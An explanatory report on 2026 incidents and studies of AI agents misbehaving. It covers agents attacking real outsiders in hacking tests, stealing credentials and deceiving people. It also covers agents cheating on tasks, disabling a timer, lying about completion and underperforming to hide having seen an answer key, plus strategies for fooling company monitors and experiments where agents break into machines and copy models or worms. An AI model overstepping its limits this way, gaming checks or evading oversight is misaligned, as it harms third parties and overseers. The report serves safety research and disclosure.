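Mythos 5 spent most of its run trying to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry programmers use to install Python software. It had read that staff at the fictional target would install a package of that name. It needed an email address to register with PyPI and a phone number to get the email address, so it looked for money to pay for a number. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company.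 The agent stole the company's passwords and used them to get further into its systems. Anthropic later concluded that all 15 were probably scanners that security firms run to check new packages.

The third, an internal research model, lost its assigned target partway through the test. It scanned about 9,000 other addresses and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

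Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and at the end of July Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. An early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it. It tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

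### What the models took to be real

In July, Anthropic argued that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. It said that in most cases the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. If so, most of these agents were mistaken rather than rogue. In September, the company withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed, because it had relied too heavily on what they wrote about their own beliefs.

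The evidence against the July account is strongest for Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers showed a date in 2026. When Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run in isolation, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly acknowledged this about 1% of the time.

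Anthropic also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 settled on the PyPI plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88% of these replays, up from 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only a line unambiguously identifying the server as live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

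*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment at AISI. The researchers replayed the GitHub attack in a simulation and edited the summary the model used to remember its earlier work. Mythos 5 continued the attack every time, even with 16 edits indicating that the developer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

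A clear warning worked better in one experiment than in the other, perhaps partly because of where it appeared. Anthropic found that a reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays if it came immediately before the model's next step, but in only 40% if it came three steps earlier.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reached whatever conclusion allowed it to continue. In a person, it would probably count as recklessness, which lies between an honest mistake and a deliberate crime. Opus 4.7's case is simpler. It recognised the company was real but assumed the attack was authorised. When investigators asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that nobody had.

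The research model's decision to stop, which Anthropic had presented in July as an encouraging sign, may have been luck. When the company replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. When the instructions offered a penalty-free way to report that the task was broken, the model gave up within four steps every time from the point where it lost its target. Together with Opus 4.6's attempts to quit, this suggests a simple precaution: give agents a working way to report that they can't complete a task.

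Training can encourage this too. Anthropic had built some impossible training tasks that rewarded models for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, and released the one without because employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's conduct.

### Access through people, and trouble from a few runs

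At OpenAI, one agent had vetoed another's plan to trick a researcher, but at AISI, Mythos 5 made deception its main method. Deception widens what "access" can mean, because an employee can still trust a helpful stranger after the company has fixed every flaw in its software. An agent can also provide references for that stranger. The deception failed this time against one alert student, though he had begun to doubt himself.

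The incidents were also very unevenly spread. At AISI, Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and a single line of activity produced most of the 19 actions. Anthropic's first review found incidents in about one run in 23,500, although most of its hacking tests have no internet connection. The runs behind its four incidents each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. A model can therefore behave well in nearly every test and still do serious damage in the rare run where it gets stuck and has time to keep trying.

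None of these agents kept running after people shut them down, but the accounts left on GitHub gave later agents a head start, much as leftover keys did on OpenAI's network.

### Do permissive tests predict ordinary use?

The public doesn't get these models in this configuration. Anthropic tested the filters from its public model Fable 5 on the records of its first three incidents and found that they would have blocked all three almost immediately. This was partly because the prompts openly described a hacking exercise, but the filters also flagged more than 40% of the steps in each run when given only the models' actions. Anthropic thinks models are unlikely to behave this way unless someone has asked them to carry out a cyberattack.

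Anthropic's other safeguards did less well. A tool that reviews an agent's actions before they happen would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the research model's. Another monitor, which reads records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did, because the model's mistaken reasoning that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. When Anthropic removed that reasoning from the records, the monitor flagged about 50%.

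The behaviour also occurs outside hacking exercises. Anthropic gave its models simulated software and data tasks that they could complete only by probing or breaking out of a sandbox. Mythos 5 attempted this in 59% of runs and the older Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, while the newer Mythos 5.1 never did. Nobody knows how often agents face such tasks in ordinary work.

Both organisations also built larger sets of simulated hacking exercises to see how common the misconduct was. Their results for the same models differ greatly.

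| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider (AISI) | Took at least one severely harmful action (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Some of the gap arises because Anthropic also counted acts such as faking an identity, and because its automated tester actively tried to provoke misconduct. Mythos 5 did worst in both sets of tests, so such tests are useful for identifying an unusually risky model. But two reasonable designs gave rates of 0.3% and 33% for the same model, so neither figure can serve as an estimate of how often an office assistant would misbehave.

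A model may behave worse in a test than it would in reality if it thinks its surroundings are fake, and better if it suspects that its values are being tested. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of AISI's simulations, but in 89% it also stated, correctly, that its tools were returning invented results. Mythos 5 considered the possibility that its values were being tested in only 2% of runs. Newer Anthropic models did so much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models had improved or had merely recognised the test.

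Low scores can also mislead when a model holds back for practical reasons. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's simulations, but its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of its task. A more capable model that reasoned the same way might get past those obstacles.

Mythos 5 said the real internet was simulated, so a model's claim that its surroundings are simulated is not enough reason to dismiss its bad behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite an OpenAI finding that models showed this belief in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, which was real work. The tests are good evidence that some models will attack outsiders when they are stuck, but poor evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere.

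AISI reported no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. That is only mildly reassuring, because the victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins, and one of Anthropic's incidents went undiscovered for about seven months.

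## METR's assessment of agents inside four AI companies

AI companies give much of their research and engineering work to agents, which often run on models not yet released to the public. An agent that misbehaves inside one of these companies is close to the company's model weights, to computing clusters large enough to run many copies of a model, and to the training of later models.

With such access, an agent could start a rogue deployment inside the company or on outside hardware, or it could sabotage the next model's training. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the AI testing organisation Apollo Research warned that such dangers can arise long before a model's release, so tests just before release come too late. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

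Agents often inherit the permissions of the employee who starts them, because stopping to ask for approval slows the work. Some companies protect model weights more strictly. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), an account by a nonprofit that covers AI risk, says that as of May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to the weights. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule.

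### What METR examined

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses how agents inside AI companies might misuse their position. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. Wijk and Cotra led the work and later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning a model writes as it works. The companies also shared private information about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company before publishing its general findings in May.

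METR assessed whole companies instead of single models, because the danger depends on a company's security as much as on its model. It sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the attempts could succeed despite the safeguards). It then asked whether agents could start a rogue deployment and how robust they could make it against investigation and attempts to shut it down. Of the six conditions for a disaster, the assessment is therefore most useful for judging motive, access, oversight and persistence, and less useful for judging whether agents would have a route to broad harm.

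### Cheating as a motive

In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish the task, or to look as if they had. The evidence came from documents that companies publish about their models, incidents they reported privately, and cheating in METR's own tests. METR rated each incident by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its limits and what it had done to avoid detection.

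On one programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts once METR had made the task hard enough. In another test, an agent asked to make a program run faster instead disabled the timer. One agent that had found the answer key made its own answer worse, reasoning that a perfect score might reveal that it had seen the key.

The 80% figure is for one model on one very difficult task, and companies report much lower rates overall. According to 80,000 Hours, the rates differ because cheating becomes common mainly when a task is very hard or impossible. Newer models are not always more honest. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for the model before it.

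One of the milder incidents shows how cheating could lead to a rogue deployment. Opus 4.6 had instructions to solve a problem with the help of an older model, GPT-3.5, but the account METR provided for this had run out of credit. The agent noted that the instructions called for GPT-3.5 but that the scorer checked only the output, so it searched online for someone offering a free AI model and used that instead. Agents usually have a limited computing budget, and one that has learned to finish tasks by any available means might start extra copies of itself to finish a task.

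However, outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. An agent that wants more computing power only until it finishes a task has little reason to keep a secret deployment running for months. The evidence that agents would want to start a rogue deployment is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they would want to defend one.

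### Strong engineering, weak strategy

The agents had considerable technical ability. METR tested them with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. When progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. In the MirrorCode benchmark, they recreated complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code.

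The agents were much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile AI. He collected 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for defeating the company's monitoring, and Anthropic's best internal models scored close to chance when asked to tell them apart. When agents attempted sabotage themselves, they gave incoherent justifications and checked their work in ways that attracted attention.

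The agents were also weak at tasks other than deception. METR gave Opus 4.7 $5,000 and four days of internet access and told it to make as much money as possible. It earned nothing in any of four runs. METR observed that agents do well when they can make many small attempts, see how each one went and improve, and badly when this is difficult or risky. It is risky for an agent hiding from investigators, since its first mistake may expose it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could fail repeatedly with little consequence, which may be why they got so far despite similar weaknesses.

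As for opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality, and that a skilled person could disable or fool some of it with modest effort. METR still thought this would be very hard for the models of the time, because they had to write out their reasoning to do anything difficult, and monitors could read it. If monitors had been able to read Rein's notes, they would have caught him almost immediately.

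### Starting a rogue deployment and keeping it running

METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

The gaps that Rein found at Anthropic might have let an agent run only about one copy of a leading model unnoticed, according to 80,000 Hours. If Redwood Research is right that causing a catastrophe would take a great many actions, a single copy would need a long time to do it. Rein estimated that Anthropic would catch a misbehaving model within days, or weeks at most. Before then, the model might plant flaws that would make later sabotage easier, but he expected staff to find and fix most of them afterwards.

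The two parts of the conclusion differ because starting a deployment is easier than keeping it going. Starting one takes a few technical steps, and an agent may already have the permissions it needs. To keep one going, agents would have to know what was watching them, hold on to their access, keep spare copies running and leave no contradictions in the many records that investigators compare. They would have to do this without a serious mistake while the people opposing them learned more about them.

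METR's reassurance therefore depends on the company investigating and acting on what it finds. OpenAI's agents used their first unauthorised message board for about seven weeks, although staff had noticed it twice. This suggests that even a fragile rogue deployment could last for weeks if nobody made ending it a priority. However, OpenAI had launched these agents itself, so they were not strictly a rogue deployment, and they had little need for stealth.

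### What the companies could withhold

METR had more independence than in its earlier work with companies because the four participants had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor changes during that week. But METR acknowledges the arrangement's limits.

Any company could withdraw silently until it had approved the release of its private information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company began the process and left. Companies could also redact or anonymize private information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that it left out some interesting supporting details without noting it.

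METR also depends on good relations with the companies. This influenced which redactions it challenged, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported nor especially relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and these concessions are more likely to have led it to understate the danger than to overstate it.

METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. That is understandable in a voluntary pilot, but one poorly defended company is enough for a rogue deployment, and readers can't tell from a joint conclusion about four companies which is the weakest. Only Anthropic had let an outsider test its monitoring from inside, so the flaws Rein found there aren't evidence that it was less secure than the others.

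### What a 3.6-month doubling time implies

In May, METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months. Its best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR times skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each AI model, it then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of completing a task from how long the task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the model's predicted chance of success is 50%. It measures how difficult a task an agent can do, not how long the agent can run on its own. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

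METR (2026) calculated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The time horizon would grow a little more than threefold in a year at the older rate and about tenfold at the newer one. At the newer rate, it would have grown roughly fivefold from March, when METR's assessment ended, to early December.

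The published time horizons are too uncertain to confirm this directly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, a leading public model at the time of the assessment, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. That is only about twice as long, but they used new, harder tasks, so the comparison does not show that progress has slowed. The internal models that a future assessment would examine may also be ahead of the public ones.

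The growth rate seems more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas one kind of systematic error could move a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026) adds, in a statistical analysis titled *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is a reason not to read too much into the early part of the trend, but today's models are well past those easier tasks.

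METR's spring finding is therefore weak evidence about what agents can do now, especially in the technical parts of a rogue deployment, such as finding software flaws and setting up machines. But robustness does not necessarily double every 3.6 months too.

One reason is that the time horizon mostly leaves out the abilities that agents lacked in the spring, because those abilities are hard to score automatically. The November tests did include some tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of them, METR asked models to design new ways of testing AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Even so, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. So judgement is improving too,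 but nobody has a reliable estimate of how fast. Stealth could improve faster than judgement in general if training models against monitors teaches them to evade monitoring.

Performance on tidy test tasks may also be a poor guide to work inside a company. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the trend-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted. A rogue deployment inside one of these companies would have to operate in the same messy surroundings, so the internal figures may be the better guide to its prospects, although they come from agents doing ordinary work rather than agents trying to hide.

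Reliability also matters, because a 50% chance of success is useful to an engineer who can try again but not to an agent that one mistake would expose. Suppose that staying hidden took 50 decisions, and that a mistake in any of them would give the agents away. If they got each decision right 98% of the time, they would get through all 50 about 36% of the time. At 99.8%, they would succeed about 90% of the time. Robustness could therefore stay low for a long time and then rise quickly, and a smooth trend in time horizons would give little warning of when that would happen.

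Finally, the robustness of a rogue deployment depends on the companies' defences. Anthropic patched weaknesses as Rein found them, and companies can use better models as better monitors. If defences improved as fast as the agents, a rogue deployment might be no harder to shut down than before. Time horizons are measured on a fixed set of tasks, so they don't measure whether defences are keeping pace with agents.

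### Assessments since the spring

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026 but appears not to have published a second Frontier Risk Report by 5 December. Its later work on Anthropic is narrower. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) checked the company's own account of the risk from misbehaving models. The review relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of that account, and the company could have blocked publication, though it redacted nothing.

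METR had much deeper access for two documents it published on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and AI's own contribution is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued. The estimate is rough, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times according to Mowshowitz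 (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Readers also cannot check most of the argument, because a majority of the document's most informative evidence was redacted. If the estimate is right, any assessment of what agents can do will go out of date sooner than it used to.

In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring, which may provide more direct evidence from inside the company. For now, the best evidence on how long a rogue deployment could survive is almost nine months old. Cotra (2026) argued in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that it is hard to set confident limits on the risk of losing control of AI even a few months ahead.

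## Experiments in which AI agents copy themselves to other machines

In the summer's incidents, people could end the misconduct by stopping the agents' runs. That would not be enough if an agent installed a working copy of a model on a stranger's computer, because people would have to find and remove each copy separately. If the copies could make further copies, one escape could also produce as many agents as a disaster would probably require. During 2026, three research teams tested how close agents are to doing this.

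### What a working copy needs

Self-replication, as *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines it, means that an agent deploys a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. This takes four things:

- a machine that the agent can reach over a network and take control of
- enough memory and processing power on that machine
- the model weights
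- software to run the model, including the agent program that connects it to tools and gives it a goal

Most computers lack the memory to run a large model at a useful speed. The model's weights must fit into fast memory, usually that of graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) used the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B for many of its tests. This model has 122 billion weights, which take up about 119 gigabytes, and it ran on two H100s, powerful Nvidia GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

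Researchers sometimes use a looser definition for models whose weights are secret. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), a copy of such an agent consists only of the agent program and its settings, while the model stays with the company that owns it. An agent can make these copies quickly, but the company can disable them by refusing their requests. Only a copy with its own weights is out of the company's reach. (Worms that spread purely as text passed between agents copy no model at all.)

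### From separate steps to a complete copy

In 2023, Megan Kinniment and colleagues at the organisation that became METR gave four simple agents 12 tasks related to acquiring resources and copying themselves. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

Two years later, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AISI published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover four abilities: obtaining resources, getting model weights out of a company, setting up copies on new hardware, and keeping them running for long periods. On 15 of the 20 families, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. AISI reported that the models tested did well at obtaining computing power, for example from cloud providers, but struggled to set up copies and keep access to the machines. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet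 pose a credible threat of self-replication.

RepliBench scored each step separately, and an agent that can do every step may still fail to complete them in sequence. Another 2025 experiment tested the whole copying process, and an open-weight model succeeded in 70% of attempts. But the researchers had given it direct access to the target machine, so it did not have to break in.

### Palisade Research's test of breaking in and copying

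In May 2026, Air and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety group Palisade Research, combined hacking and self-copying in one experiment. Each run used two isolated environments on a GPU server. One held the agent and a set of model weights, and the other ran a web application with a planted security flaw. A single prompt told the agent to break into the second environment, find its login details and install a full copy of the model and agent program there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered a query.

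The open-weight models copied their own weights. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have no access to theirs, so they copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead.

| Model running the attack | Weights it copied | Successes / runs without a refusal | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 9 / 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 0 / 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 4 / 31 | 13% |
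| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 / 48 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 2 / 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 6 / 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 29 / 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 0 / 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen's | 0 / 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 12 / 36 | 33% |

The 81% for Opus 4.6, the figure that drew the most attention, measures how often it installed a different, less capable model, not how often it copied itself. Opus 4.6 kept running on remote servers throughout. The model it installed succeeded only 19% of the time when it had to carry out the attack itself. Air and colleagues treat the Claude and GPT results as an estimate of what open-weight models will achieve when they catch up.

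The success rates leave out runs in which the model refused, and GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs. Counting refusals as failures, its success rate was 15%, while that of Opus 4.6, which refused only four times, was still above 70%. The samples are also small. A measured rate of 33% from 36 runs is compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 50%, so Qwen3.6-27B may be somewhat better or worse than GPT-5.4 rather than equal to it.

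The rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, which took nine months, happened because the models got better at installing software on an unfamiliar machine, not because they got better at hacking. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 already gained full control of the target in every run they did not refuse. Opus 4 usually failed to transfer the weights, and Opus 4.5 usually transferred them but could not get the model to respond. Installing software is routine work that companies want agents to be good at.

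Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. They rented machines with GPUs in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B once, on the Canadian machine. It broke into the American machine, installed a copy of itself there and gave the copy its original prompt. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the next one to the Indian machine. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help, and the last copy was ready to continue when the researchers ended the experiment.

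The experiment showed that a chain of copies is possible but did not measure how often one succeeds. If each step worked a third of the time, as in the single-copy test, a three-step chain would succeed about once in 27 attempts. The researchers also prepared each target and set up every machine so that the agent could find the next one.

### A worm that devises its own attacks

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. Older worms, such as WannaCry in 2017, carry a fixed set of attacks, so repairing the flaws those attacks use is enough to stop them. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., June 2026) describes an experimental worm that uses an open-weight language model to work out an attack for each machine it encounters.

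The researchers built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. Each had at least one planted weakness of a kind common in real companies. In each of 15 runs, they released the worm from one machine and left it alone for seven days. On average, it took full control of 23.1 machines and started copies of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original.

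Single attempts often failed. The newsletter Import AI (2026) multiplied the success rates for finding a weakness, exploiting it and installing a copy, and put the chance of a complete attack at about 37%. Most failed break-ins were due to errors in the attack code, even though the worm had correctly worked out what to attack. A failed attempt did little to hold the worm back, because other copies could try the same machine again. If each attempt had an independent 37% chance, at least one of three attempts would succeed 75% of the time. METR found agents to be good at this kind of trial and error, and the experimental network had no defences that would set the worm back after a failed attempt.

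The worm can also run on stolen computing power. When it captures a machine with a suitable GPU, it installs the language model there. Copies on weaker machines send their prompts to that model, and if its machine goes down, they switch to another machine running the model. The attacker pays nothing for each new infection, and no AI company can cut off the worm's access to the model.

However, Guan and colleagues tested this separately from the week-long runs. In those runs, the worm's reasoning ran entirely on a shared pool of the researchers' own GPUs, because they had only 30 and wanted to run several networks at once. In the separate test, the worm set up a working model and a new copy of itself on a captured GPU machine in 68.8% of 32 attempts. No run showed a worm surviving for a week on stolen computing power alone, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that it might spread more slowly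 if it had to rely on that.

The researchers also gave the worm more help than Palisade's agents had. The model kept making errors when it tried to install the worm on unfamiliar machines on its own, so the researchers wrote tools that did most of the installation. With these tools, the model installed the worm on 88% of the machines it had captured.

The most worrying result for defenders is that the worm could exploit flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. On three extra machines with such flaws, it took full control in 41 of 67 attempts when given the published warnings about them. To protect itself from such a worm, a company would have to keep repairing new flaws, and it may have only days to repair each one.

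The worm's weak point is that it spreads slowly. It took about five days to reach half of a small network because each target required hundreds of queries to the language model. Older worms launch ready-made attacks as fast as the network allows. Guan and colleagues expect defenders to lose some of this advantage as models and hardware get faster.

### When copies multiply and when they die out

Whether a population of copies grows depends on how many new copies each one makes, on average, before somebody removes it:

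**new copies per copy = attempts per hour × success rate × hours before removal**

If the result is above one, each generation is larger than the last. If it is below one, the copies die out.

Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt takes 50 minutes and defenders remove each copy after two hours. Air and colleagues report that a replication took 30 to 60 minutes, but the two hours are an assumption. Each copy then has time for 2.4 attempts. At a 33% success rate, it makes about 0.8 new copies, so a starting population of 100 would shrink to about ten by the tenth generation. At an 81% success rate, it makes about 1.9, and the same population would grow to about 77,000.

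A modest improvement in agents could therefore turn an outbreak that dies out into one that grows, but defenders can prevent that growth by removing copies faster. At a 33% success rate, the outbreak dies out if defenders remove copies within two and a half hours, and at 81% they have about an hour.

Companies rarely detect intruders that fast. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days. If copies lasted that long, each would make about 17 more, even at Opus 4's 6% success rate. The success rate would then hardly matter, and the number of suitable machines would limit the spread.

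The formula leaves out the supply of suitable machines. A generation of 77,000 copies needs 77,000 machines that are reachable, vulnerable, powerful enough and not already taken by another copy. If half of the machines a copy tries are unsuitable, the 1.9 in the example falls to just below one. Guan and colleagues saw a limited supply slow the spread even though every machine in their network was vulnerable. The spread was roughly linear at first, then slowed as the remaining machines became harder to capture.

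The inputs would also change during a real outbreak. Agents would spend time searching for targets, which Palisade's agents did not have to do, and defenders who had found one copy would know what to look for. But a copy might attack several machines at once or return to machines that defenders had cleaned. The 81% case also assumes copies as capable as Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.6 made copies of Qwen, not of itself.

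### Which machines could run a copy

Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding reachable servers that have suitable GPUs and are easy enough to break into. They did not test this search. Only a small share of internet-connected servers have the right hardware, though the share is growing and capable models are getting smaller. Qwen3.6-27B needs a single A100, an older Nvidia chip that rents for $1–2 an hour, and Air and colleagues expect it could run on high-end consumer hardware.

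The most capable models need far more hardware. Some may have more than five trillion parameters, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). If each parameter takes about one byte, as in the Qwen model, the weights would fill five terabytes, and it would take more than 60 H100s just to hold them. Clusters that large exist, but they are expensive, and their owners have good reason to monitor their use. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, one expert, Watkins, says that a model as powerful as Mythos could not currently replicate itself because of the resources it needs. Such a model could still install a smaller one on other people's machines, as Opus 4.6 did with Qwen.

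At the other extreme, cheap household devices are very numerous and often poorly secured. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) reports tests by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous uses of AI. The team connected 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, and split a Google model with 26 billion parameters among them. The model worked, but *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) gives its speed as 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that rate, a 1,000-token plan takes about 43 minutes to write.

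In a second test, the team put an AI worm on one of eight cloud computers that behaved like Android devices. Its task was to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face had used to investigate the attack on its servers, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. They did better when earlier copies left them notes. According to Nolan, the first generation completed the set-up task 45% of the time, and the best of the later generations 84%.

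Zhou and Freeman predicted that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. But they would only be matching it on a test that made the break-in easy. The smallest models are also unreliable. Saxton tried a one-billion-parameter model on a home computer with four gigabytes of memory. The model was told to control only three listed devices, but it tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist.

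An AI agent that copied itself onto household devices could persist there, but it would gain little computing power. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports that each copy would probably take a day or more. If the number of infected devices doubled every three days and nothing slowed the spread, it could grow from one to two million in about nine weeks. Criminals have already infected that many devices with ordinary malware, in a network called Kimwolf. Together, Kimwolf's devices have about as much computing power as 40 H100s, enough to run only about 20 copies of Palisade's larger Qwen model even if an agent could combine that power perfectly. Hijacked devices can do harm without much reasoning, for instance by flooding a website with traffic, but ordinary malware does that too.

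### How much the test conditions helped the agents

Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, said that the environments in Palisade's tests were "like soft jelly in many cases". He added, as quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, that the results might look much less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues concede that each of their targets had one simple flaw, had none of the layers of defence that companies use, and stored login details where real applications rarely keep them. They reply that agents' hacking ability is improving separately and that their contribution is to show what happens after a break-in.

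The attack on Hugging Face strengthened that reply, because OpenAI's agents broke into a company with real defences. They did not install copies of a model there, so nobody has yet observed an agent both break into a defended organisation and install a copy on its machines. It remains unclear how many organisations have both security weak enough for agents to break in and hardware powerful enough to run a copy.

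Guan and colleagues acknowledged similar limitations in their worm experiment. Every machine in the network had a weakness and could reach every other, and none ran software to detect intruders. They argue that these conditions limit what their prototype could do in practice, but not what a better worm could do. They also left out features that would have helped the worm hide. David Lie, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto who commented on their manuscript, told Scientific American that the work was a "wake-up call" to develop countermeasures.

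The Anthropic tests had the weakest barrier, since the devices required no password. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the software project Rocky Linux, objected on X that Anthropic had "engineered" the experiment to succeed and that the results still fell short of the headline claim. He is right that the experiment does not show a small model spreading on its own, but Zhou and Freeman acknowledge this. According to Saxton, they describe their results as an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." The finding that a model can run on hardware worth about $800 does not depend on how easy the break-in was.

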